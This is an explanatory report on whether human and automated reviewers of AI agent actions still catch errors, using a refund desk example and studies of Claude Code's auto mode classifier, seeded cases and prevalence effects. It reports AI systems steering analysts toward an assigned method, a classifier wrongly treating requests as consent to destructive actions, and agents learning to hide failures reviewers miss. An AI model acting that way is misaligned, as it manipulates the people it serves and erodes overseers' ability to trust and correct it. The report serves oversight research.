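People who read the weekly sample found problems that did not show up in any of the scores. Some explanations matched stand-up comedians by genre but ignored their very different cultural settings, and others met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Because each revision changes the standard, scores from before and after it belong to different baselines.

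## What a rising approval rate can mean

A control chart can show that the refund desk's approval rate really has risen from 93% to 97%, but the cause could be a change in the AI system, the reviewers or the complaints. Simple algebra shows why any of the three could produce the same rise, and what else the desk has to measure.

### Bad proposals and the miss rate

Let p be the share of proposals that are bad and m the miss rate (the share of those that reviewers approve). Assume for now that reviewers never reject a good proposal. Every rejection is then a bad proposal that a reviewer caught, so rejections make up p(1 − m) of all proposals and

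approval rate = 1 − p(1 − m).

Suppose 10% of the 10,000 proposals in the baseline week were bad and reviewers missed 30% of those. They rejected 700 of the 1,000 bad proposals and approved the other 300, so the approval rate was 93%. The desk's own checks suggest similar figures. The audit of approvals suggested that 306 were wrong, and the blind second review disputed about 70 of the 700 rejections. If the second reviewer was right about all 70, the AI system made 306 + 630 = 936 bad proposals, and reviewers missed 33% of them.

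A year later, the approval rate could have reached 97% in either of these ways:

| | Baseline week | Better proposals | Weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are bad (p) | 10% | 4.3% | 10% |
| Miss rate (m) | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Approval rate | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Rejections per week | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrongly approved actions per week | 300 (3%) | 129 (1.3%) | 700 (7%) |

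The desk makes less than half as many mistakes as before if the proposals have improved, and more than twice as many if review has weakened. The approval rate and the number of rejections are the same in both cases.

Many other combinations of p and m also produce a 97% approval rate, which requires only that p(1 − m) equals 3%. The share of wrongly approved actions is then pm = p − 3%. If 6% of proposals are bad and reviewers miss half of them, the desk wrongly approves 300 refunds a week, the same number as in the baseline week. In that case, the AI system has improved, but the reviewers have become less careful, and the two changes cancel out. The desk wrongly approves fewer refunds than before only if the share of bad proposals has fallen below 6%.

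A new random audit of approvals would usually distinguish a rise caused entirely by better proposals from one caused entirely by weaker review. In a sample of 200, auditors should find about three errors in the first case and about 14 in the second, compared with six or seven in the baseline week. This works only if the auditors still apply last year's standard.

### Rejections of good proposals

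Reviewers also reject some good proposals. If f is the share of good proposals that they reject, the full formula is

approval rate = 1 − p(1 − m) − (1 − p)f.

The approval rate can also rise because reviewers stop rejecting good refunds. Suppose that in a different baseline week, 500 proposals (5%) were bad, and reviewers caught 300 of them but also rejected 400 good refunds. The approval rate was again 93%. If training then ended the mistaken rejections, the rate would rise to 97%. That would be an improvement, because 400 more customers would get the refunds they were due, while the number of wrongly approved refunds would stay at 200.

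When bad proposals are rare, the approval rate depends mostly on f and hardly at all on the miss rate. If 1% of proposals are bad and reviewers went from catching all of them to catching none, the approval rate would rise by only one percentage point.

An approval rate can rise mainly because a reviewer wrongly blocks fewer ordinary actions, even as it misses a larger share of dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting of the programming assistant Claude Code in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Its quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. If 1% of actions were dangerous, the first stage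 alone would approve 90.7% of all actions, and both stages together would approve 98.8%. Additional missed dangerous actions would account for only about 0.1 percentage points of that increase, although the miss rate more than doubled. The 17% figure is based on just 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

People show the same trade-off. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how the wording of an approval prompt affects the decision, with 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests for each design. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. With the most informative design, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and 85.8% of the legitimate ones.

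At a desk where 10% of proposals are bad, those figures would give approval rates of 88.0% and 79.7%. About five points of the eight-point difference would come from good proposals that reviewers turned down, and about three from bad ones they caught. So a new layout for the review screen could move the approval rate by several points without any change in the staff or the AI system. The desk should record the versions of the screen, the model and the policy.

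### Easier cases

The approval rate can also rise because the complaints have become easier. If reviewers approve 98% of proposals on routine complaints and 78% on complex ones, both in the baseline week and a year later, the overall rate still rises when a larger share of the complaints is routine.

| Type of complaint | Approval rate in both weeks | Share in baseline week | Share one year later |
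|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 75% | 95% |
| Complex | 78% | 25% | 5% |
| Overall approval rate | | 93% | 97% |

Perhaps the shop has stopped selling a complicated product, or customers with difficult problems now phone instead. If reviewers miss 30% of bad proposals of both types, wrongly approved refunds fall from 300 to 129 a week, the same number as with better proposals. But the AI system hasn't improved at any particular kind of complaint, and the errors will return if the complex cases do.

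*Case-mix adjustment* removes this effect by asking what the approval rate would have been if the mix had stayed the same:

adjusted rate = Σ w_k a_k,

where w_k is the share of type k in the baseline week and a_k is its approval rate now. For the desk, this is 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 78% = 93%. The adjusted rate hasn't moved, so the change in mix explains the whole rise. The same kind of calculation ruled out case mix as the explanation for UnitedHealthcare's rising denials.

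When the mix and the approval rates change together, the estimated effect of each depends on which mix is used for the adjustment. Suppose complex complaints fall to 10% of the total and reviewers now approve 88% of them, while the rate for routine complaints stays at 98%. The overall rate is again 97%. With the baseline mix, the adjusted rate is 95.5%, so by this measure 2.5 points of the rise come from the higher approval rate for complex cases. With the new mix in both weeks, the rate would have risen from 96% to 97%, so only one point does. The two results differ because complex cases make up a larger share of the baseline mix. The desk should choose one mix in advance and keep to it, so that nobody can pick the more flattering figure afterwards.

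The adjusted rate is also noisier. Complex complaints are only 5% of the total, or 500 a week, but they count for a quarter of the adjusted rate. Chance typically moves the adjusted rate by about 0.48 percentage points a week, compared with 0.17 points for the unadjusted rate. The desk could combine several weeks of data to reduce the noise.

The labels need to be reliable as well. If the AI system sorts complaints into routine and complex, an update could change the sorting. Suppose the system starts to label 1,000 typical complex complaints as routine. Reviewers make the same decisions as before, but the approval rate for "routine" complaints falls to 95.6% and the adjusted rate to 91.2%. Categories based on facts that the AI system doesn't control, such as the product or the amount, are safer. Even then, complaints within a category can become easier, and adjustment can't detect that.

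The adjusted rate also cannot distinguish better proposals from weaker review. If it has risen, the desk still has to find out whether p or m changed.

The mix of cases can also shift towards harder work. Anthropic found in its economic research that people are giving Claude Code more complex and more valuable tasks. If harder tasks lead to more bad proposals, an unchanged approval rate could mean that reviewers have become less careful.

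### Actions that leave the queue

A standing permission changes which proposals reviewers see, which can hide a change in their behaviour. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 proposals a week and reject 700. They then become careless and reject only 300, while standing permissions let 5,714 familiar refunds a week skip review. If reviewers would have approved all of those refunds, they now see 4,286 proposals and reject 300. The approval rate is still 93%, so a chart of it would not show that reviewers had become careless.

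A permission to skip review can also raise the approval rate. Suppose the AI system proposes 1,000 refunds a week for opened software, and reviewers reject 400 of them. A manager then lets all such refunds through automatically. Reviewers now see the remaining 9,000 proposals and reject 300, so the approval rate rises to 96.7%. Their judgement hasn't changed, but the shop pays out 400 refunds a week that they would have refused. The desk can spot both situations if it reports the number of actions that skipped review alongside the approval rate, and audits a random sample of those actions.

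*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the trade-off for AI agents generally. "Always allow" buttons spare people repetitive prompts but also widen the set of actions that nobody checks, without drawing attention to it. The remaining prompts are often hard to judge because many products show only the raw command on a single line.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow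 everything. The counts don't measure how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because they leave out sessions that nobody reported.

### The approval figures for Claude Code

The best-known approval rates for an AI agent come from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in its March 2026 post on auto mode that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it gave the figure as 97%.

These figures are not evidence of a trend, though they happen to match the refund desk's two numbers. Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it calculated its figure, over what period or for which users, so it may not have measured the two in the same way. Users had also been able to switch to auto mode in the meantime. This would have lowered the approval rate among the remaining users if those who approved everything without reading switched first, and raised it if the more critical users did.

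The settings also affect which prompts users see. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode lets Claude Code read files in the user's working folders without asking, and another mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless someone changes the setting. Any later approval rate for manual prompts will therefore come largely from people who chose to keep being asked.

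Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. The company interprets the contrast as a sign of habit, since the same people do push back when they look at something properly. That may be right, but plans and prompts are also very different. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it just to ask for a different approach, whereas a prompt often concerns one harmless command. The formula's p could therefore be far higher for plans, and users would then reject plans more often even if they read both with equal care.

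A 3% rejection rate for prompts would be ideal if 3% of the commands were bad and users caught them all, but alarming if 20% were bad. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In its experiment, testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, which is much better evidence of careless review than the 97% approval rate.

### A new way of supervising, or habit?

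Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues that people who approve fewer actions one by one may still be supervising. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is one continuous stretch of Claude's work.

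The researchers conclude that people change how they oversee Claude as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight, and requiring a person to approve every action could cause delays without improving safety.

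Figures from Anthropic's own staff are consistent with proposals getting better. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the model, the product and the users' habits.

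The study offers other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input from them. The product also requires manual approval by default, so some of the shift to automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never wanted. Software is also unusually easy to supervise in this way because users can test the result.

The comparison also calls for caution because it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Turns probably also last longer without pauses for approval, which leaves more time to interrupt each one.

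Many interruptions have little to do with catching dangerous actions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption can also come too late, which matters less if the action can be undone. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But at the refund desk, money may be hard to recover once it has left the account.

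Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, give more weight to habit and fatigue. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully
- 33.6% said they skim them
- 20.6% said they approve by default
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time

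Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval can reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee stopped paying attention after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, read nothing and only tested the result. The researchers warn designers against software that learns from past clicks on "allow", because it could treat a click made in a moment of impatience as lasting permission.

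Some of the survey's results also support Anthropic's reading. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. But 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. One person can do all of these things, depending on the task and the time available.

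Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, online communities and social media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. The answers are also self-reports, and the researchers think the share who have become less careful is probably an underestimate. They asked people for their reasons, which Anthropic's researchers had to guess from the behavior they observed, but they didn't observe what people did. Neither study measured the miss rate, the share of bad actions that people approved.

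People and an AI system may also come to agree more often because reviewers adopt the system's preferences, even where its proposals are no better than the alternatives. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst faced four choices between two reasonable methods. The researchers had told each agent to favour one of the two methods, chosen at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

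The analysts chose the method the agent favoured in 86% of cases, when about 50% would be expected without any influence. Those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments changed their minds 60% of the time if the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time if it agreed. The researchers had assigned the agents' preferences at random, so better proposals can't explain the agreement. Nor can a failure to catch errors, since both methods were defensible.

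Asking the analysts would not have revealed much of this, because 52% said in a questionnaire afterwards that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports Anthropic's caveats that the experiment covered a single task and that the agents had instructions to take a side. An ordinary assistant might have less influence.

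At the refund desk, the same thing could happen whenever a refund and a replacement are both acceptable. If the AI system starts to favour refunds and reviewers come to prefer them too, the approval rate will rise and auditors will find no extra errors, because each refund is defensible. The desk could detect the change by having some reviewers decide a random sample of complaints before seeing the AI system's proposals, then comparing their choices with those of reviewers who saw the proposals first.

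## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

The refund desk's approval rate of 97% could mean that reviewers still miss 30% of bad proposals or that they now miss 70%. The desk can measure the miss rate directly by giving reviewers proposals it knows are bad and counting how many they approve.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case should look like any other to the reviewer. Auditors might take an old complaint, change the name and order number, and attach a wrong proposal, such as a refund for goods the customer never returned. The payment software has to stop the refund if the reviewer approves it, and the desk has to leave seeded cases out of its other figures. Some of the seeded proposals should be correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

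Fifty seeded bad proposals are enough to tell a miss rate of 30% from one of 70%, since reviewers would approve about 15 in the first case and 35 in the second. They are too few to detect a modest rise in the miss rate. If reviewers approve 15 of 50, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 18% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the desk would need about 350 seeded cases in each of the two periods it compares.

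In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a working hospital over nine months. Each mammogram carried an invented name and number, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognising a test case. All 14 had given written consent to take part.

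The researchers added the cases slowly so that cancer would stay rare. Even so, cancer cases rose from about 0.3% to 1% of the workload. If reviewers receive 1,000 bad proposals a week, adding 50 seeded ones makes little difference. If the AI system improved until only 30 a week were bad, the same 50 would more than double the number of errors in the queue, which might make reviewers more alert.

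Seeded cases also have to be as hard as real ones. Airport X-ray software inserts images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cautions that these images may not yet look real enough to change how often screeners expect a threat. At the refund desk, a seeded set made only from errors that reviewers had caught would be too easy, and the measured miss rate would be too low. Evans and colleagues avoided this by including mammograms that doctors had originally passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The desk could likewise include refunds that reviewers approved but that later turned out to be wrong.

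### Second reviews and comparisons between reviewers

Auditors can seed only the kinds of error they know about. A blind second review of real proposals can also find unexpected errors. If the second reviewer finds S bad proposals and the first reviewer had rejected B of those, then

estimated miss rate of the first reviewer = 1 − B/S.

Suppose 1,000 proposals include 100 bad ones, and each of two reviewers catches 70. We can estimate the first reviewer's miss rate from the share of the second reviewer's catches that the first missed. If their misses are independent, both catch the same 49, and the estimate is 1 − 49/70 = 30%, which is right. But if 60 of the bad proposals are obvious and both reviewers always catch them, while each catches a quarter of the 40 subtle ones, each still catches 70. About 62 of those catches are now the same, so the estimate falls to about 11%. People with the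 same training tend to overlook the same things, so a second review usually makes the first look better than it was. Giving the second reviewer more time or evidence helps. A third person should settle disagreements, since the second verdict can also be wrong.

The desk can also compare reviewers. If it assigns cases at random, each of fifty reviewers gets about the same mix, and large differences in their rejection rates must come from the reviewers. A single week is too short to show this. If each reviewer handles 200 cases a week and the rejection rate is 7%, a typical reviewer rejects 14, but chance alone would produce at least one reviewer with six or fewer rejections in almost half of all weeks. Over eight weeks, a reviewer who rejected 48 when colleagues averaged 112 would stand out. The comparison doesn't show who is right, however, and it can't detect a decline that all reviewers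 share.

### Review time and other indirect signs

Behavioural signs take less work to collect because software can record how reviewers behave without any seeded cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, lists several. Review time is a warning sign if it falls while the approval rate stays the same, or if it doesn't rise for more complex actions. Another warning sign is that reviewers disagree with the AI system less over time. The paper also suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

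Review time is a weak sign of whether reviewers still catch errors, because people can work faster without working worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Long review times can also mislead, because a reviewer may have left a case open during a break.

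Requests for evidence have a similar weakness. A reviewer can open a photograph without looking at it, and if a new screen showed every photograph at once, the requests would stop even if reviewers were just as careful as before. Mitchell and colleagues propose this measure as new and report no test of it. A falling rate of disagreement is as ambiguous as a rising approval rate. These signs are most useful for deciding where to place seeded cases. If one team's typical review time drops from 40 seconds to 10, that team should get more seeded cases the following week.

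### Why detection can fall as the AI system improves

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. People with the aid were worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

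How often errors occur can also affect whether reviewers catch them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. In the first experiment they varied how often any tool was present, and in the second they used targets that appeared at different rates.

| Experiment | How often the target appeared | Share of targets missed |
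|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 7% |
| First | 1% | 30% |
| Second | 44% | 11% |
| Second | 10% | 25% |
| Second | 1% | 52% |

The second experiment suggests that people can be good at spotting common targets and still miss rare ones. Similarly, players of a mobile game that involves searching luggage found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So if the desk seeds only common errors, it can't assume that reviewers would catch an unusual one.

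Part of the explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Signal detection theory describes this mathematically. Suppose each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for good proposals and d for bad ones. If a share p of proposals is bad, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject a proposal only if the impression is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one. The resulting miss rate is

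m = Φ(−d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting d to 2.69 gives the desk's baseline miss rate of 30% when 10% of proposals are bad. The table shows what happens if the AI system then improves while the reviewers' ability to tell good from bad stays exactly the same.

| Share of proposals that are bad | Miss rate | Bad proposals per week | Wrongly approved per week |
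|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 40% | 500 | 201 |
| 1% | 64% | 100 | 64 |

A better AI system can therefore lower reviewers' detection rate without making them lazier or less skilled. In this model the desk still makes fewer mistakes overall, so the change does no harm if all errors are equally serious. It is a problem if the remaining bad proposals are the most damaging ones, or if managers still count on reviewers to catch 70% of bad proposals.

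Reviewers can offset the effect by treating a wrong approval as worse than a wrong rejection. If 1% of proposals are bad and reviewers give a wrong approval ten times the weight of a wrong rejection, the model's miss rate falls from 64% to 31%. Each week they would catch 33 more bad refunds and reject about 128 more good ones.

People don't calculate thresholds, but similar results have appeared in practice. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested missed 30% of the seeded cancers in the clinic. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The two settings also differed in other ways, although one would expect doctors to try harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients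 were real. If the desk tested reviewers on a training day with half the cases bad, the result would probably overstate how well they catch errors in routine work.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the effect in airport staff as well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists further examples, from driving hazards to skin lesions. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the search was fairly easy. All of these are visual searches, and the size of the effect is unknown for different tasks such as reading a refund request or a computer command.

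Researchers disagree about how easily misses of rare targets can be prevented. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses are hasty responses, and that people catch them if they can correct themselves. The desk would therefore hold approved refunds for a few minutes so that reviewers could take them back. Simply slowing people down is less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including forced slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. The desk can use seeded test cases to measure its miss rate,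 but they may not lower it.

### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest direct test of people who approve an AI agent's actions, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a special test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

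The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
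| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier missed the same 110 commands. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The figures also show the weakness of estimating total errors from the overlap between what two reviewers catch. If the testers and the classifier missed commands independently, the total number of dangerous commands would be about 143 × 937/137 = 978, which is 75 fewer than the true number of 1,053. The estimate is too low because testers mostly refused commands that were also easy for the classifier to catch.

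Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that people pay less attention after approving many prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the command, or how many testers were in each group. Testers who approved everything may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

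The setting makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The testers weren't risking their own files and may reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe, so they had less reason to refuse than a programmer would on a real project. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones might have got past even more people. The study also gives no figures for how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands from the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

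Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded the next day. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for "more independent confirmation" in response to Anthropic's separate claims about attacks with hidden instructions. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the tester study either.

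*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers related evidence from outside Anthropic. In one design it tested, participants wrote rules beforehand about which actions an agent could take, which it must never take and which it should ask about. During the trial, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the task required. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. The 148 exclude actions that participants refused, so these figures don't give a miss rate. But participants saw fewer prompts for such actions under this design than under the others and still approved them more often, so fewer interruptions did not by themselves make people careful. The comparison has a flaw, since the prompts covered only the kinds of action that participants had chosen to be asked about and perhaps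 minded less.

### Automated reviewers need checking too

Even if the classifier is much better than a distracted person, it still misses some dangerous actions. The earlier version described in Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. The 11% miss rate in the August study is within the margin of error of that figure, and the test cases were different, so the two results don't show that the classifier improved.

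The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar action later in the session. An automated reviewer at the refund desk could make the same mistake by treating last week's exception for a customer as permission for another. The desk's seeded set should therefore include proposals that cite an approval that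 doesn't quite cover them.

Automated reviewers are easier to test than people. The desk can run 1,000 seeded cases through an automated reviewer overnight, and a measured miss rate of 11% would typically be off by only one percentage point due to chance. The desk should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the instructions. It also needs people to check a random sample of the cases the reviewer allowed, with time to read each one properly, because the seeded set won't contain new kinds of error.

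Counting blocked actions is a poor substitute for testing. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a denial since mid-May, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at the 0.4% false-block rate given in the March post, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial. If Gusto's sessions were typically that long, every denial could have been a mistake.

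A comparison of actual harm would be more informative, and Anthropic attempted one with sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

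These percentages don't show the rate of serious harm across all sessions, because that also depends on how many sessions of each kind were flagged. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking of the two modes. Users also choose their mode, and those who prefer manual approval may be doing riskier work. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions personally when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

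### Training on approvals

Careless approvals can also affect the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that begins when developers train or evaluate a system on whether people approve its work. Tired reviewers approve quickly and accept any explanation that reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes, the system learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely, which makes their later approvals even weaker evidence that the work is good.

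Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct proposals that come with a long, hesitant explanation and 95% of wrong ones that come with a short, confident one. Training on approvals alone would favour the wrong proposals. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if most approvals are right. A system might also learn which failures people tend to notice and hide the others.

Mitchell and colleagues support each link with earlier research, but they don't show the whole loop operating in a deployed system. They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality before using them for training. Seeded cases could provide that measure. If a team misses 70% of the seeded errors, the desk has good reason not to send that team's approvals to the vendor as examples of good work. They also propose tracking whether the system's writing becomes more confident or easier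 to skim as reviewers show more signs of fatigue.

### Surveillance, gaming and the objections

Managers can use any of these measurements against the staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. They also warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for it. If the desk praised reviewers who spend at least 20 seconds on each case, many would simply wait 20 seconds. Seeded cases are harder to game, but only if reviewers can't recognise them.

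The desk can limit both risks by reporting results by team. If fifty seeded errors a week are spread over fifty reviewers, each reviewer gets one a week, so even a rough miss rate for one person would take about a year. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives staff less reason to hide their mistakes than a penalty would. Telling reviewers that seeded cases exist, without saying which they are, would also be fairer than testing them in secret.

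Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They answer three objections, including that reviewers will adapt as they did to search engines. They reply that a person judges a search result before using it, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a long plan. They also cite people's own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity during essay writing with AI, but these are weak evidence of permanent decline. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within single sessions, so it can't show whether people learn to pace themselves over months.

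Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired person won't read a better explanation either, and that some explanations increase misplaced trust. The interface test in which participants became faster and more confident but not more accurate supports them on this point. Software also can't replace breaks, rotation and enough staff.

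The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated such systems, that current rules require oversight, and that training on human preferences depends on the same unreliable approvals. Their reply is weaker against using separate automated reviewers, which did far better than people in Anthropic's test. Their remedies do include automated checks, with human attention reserved for decisions that need it.

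If the desk put people behind an automated reviewer, they would be a weaker check than if they reviewed every proposal themselves, because they would see fewer errors. If 10% of proposals were bad and the automated reviewer blocked 89% of those, only about 1.2% of the proposals that reached people would be bad. In the signal detection model above, their miss rate would rise from 30% to about 62%. People would probably do better on a smaller queue containing the doubtful cases, where errors are common enough to keep them looking.

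## How exceptional actions become routine

Reviewers at the refund desk knowingly approved 100 refunds that broke the spending limit in the baseline week and 400 in a week one year later. Exceptions can multiply like this without anyone deciding that the limit no longer applies. Seeded cases test whether reviewers notice a bad proposal, so they can't explain why reviewers approve a refund they know breaks the limit.

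An exception might start to become routine in December, when the queue is long and a courier has lost a regular customer's Christmas order. The refund is over the limit, the manager is away, and the reviewer approves it as a special case. No harm follows, the customer is grateful, and no auditor asks about the payment.

In January a colleague gets a similar complaint and cites the December case as a precedent. The first reviewer had to explain why the customer deserved an exception, but the colleague only has to explain why the new case resembles the old one. Later cases can end up quite different from the first, because each only has to resemble the one before. If each refund exceeds the last by 5%, the fifteenth is about twice the first.

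By spring, reviewers are approving dozens of these refunds a week, and a manager creates a standing permission for anyone who has been a customer for five years. This saves time and treats similar customers alike, but nobody asks any longer whether a particular refund is justified.

Meanwhile, if two of the fifty reviewers leave and are replaced each month, about 19 of the fifty will be newcomers after a year. They learn the job from colleagues and old cases, in which long-standing customers always got their money. To them this is normal practice, and refusing such a customer would need a special reason.

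### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance* in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas on a very cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold. The company's managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

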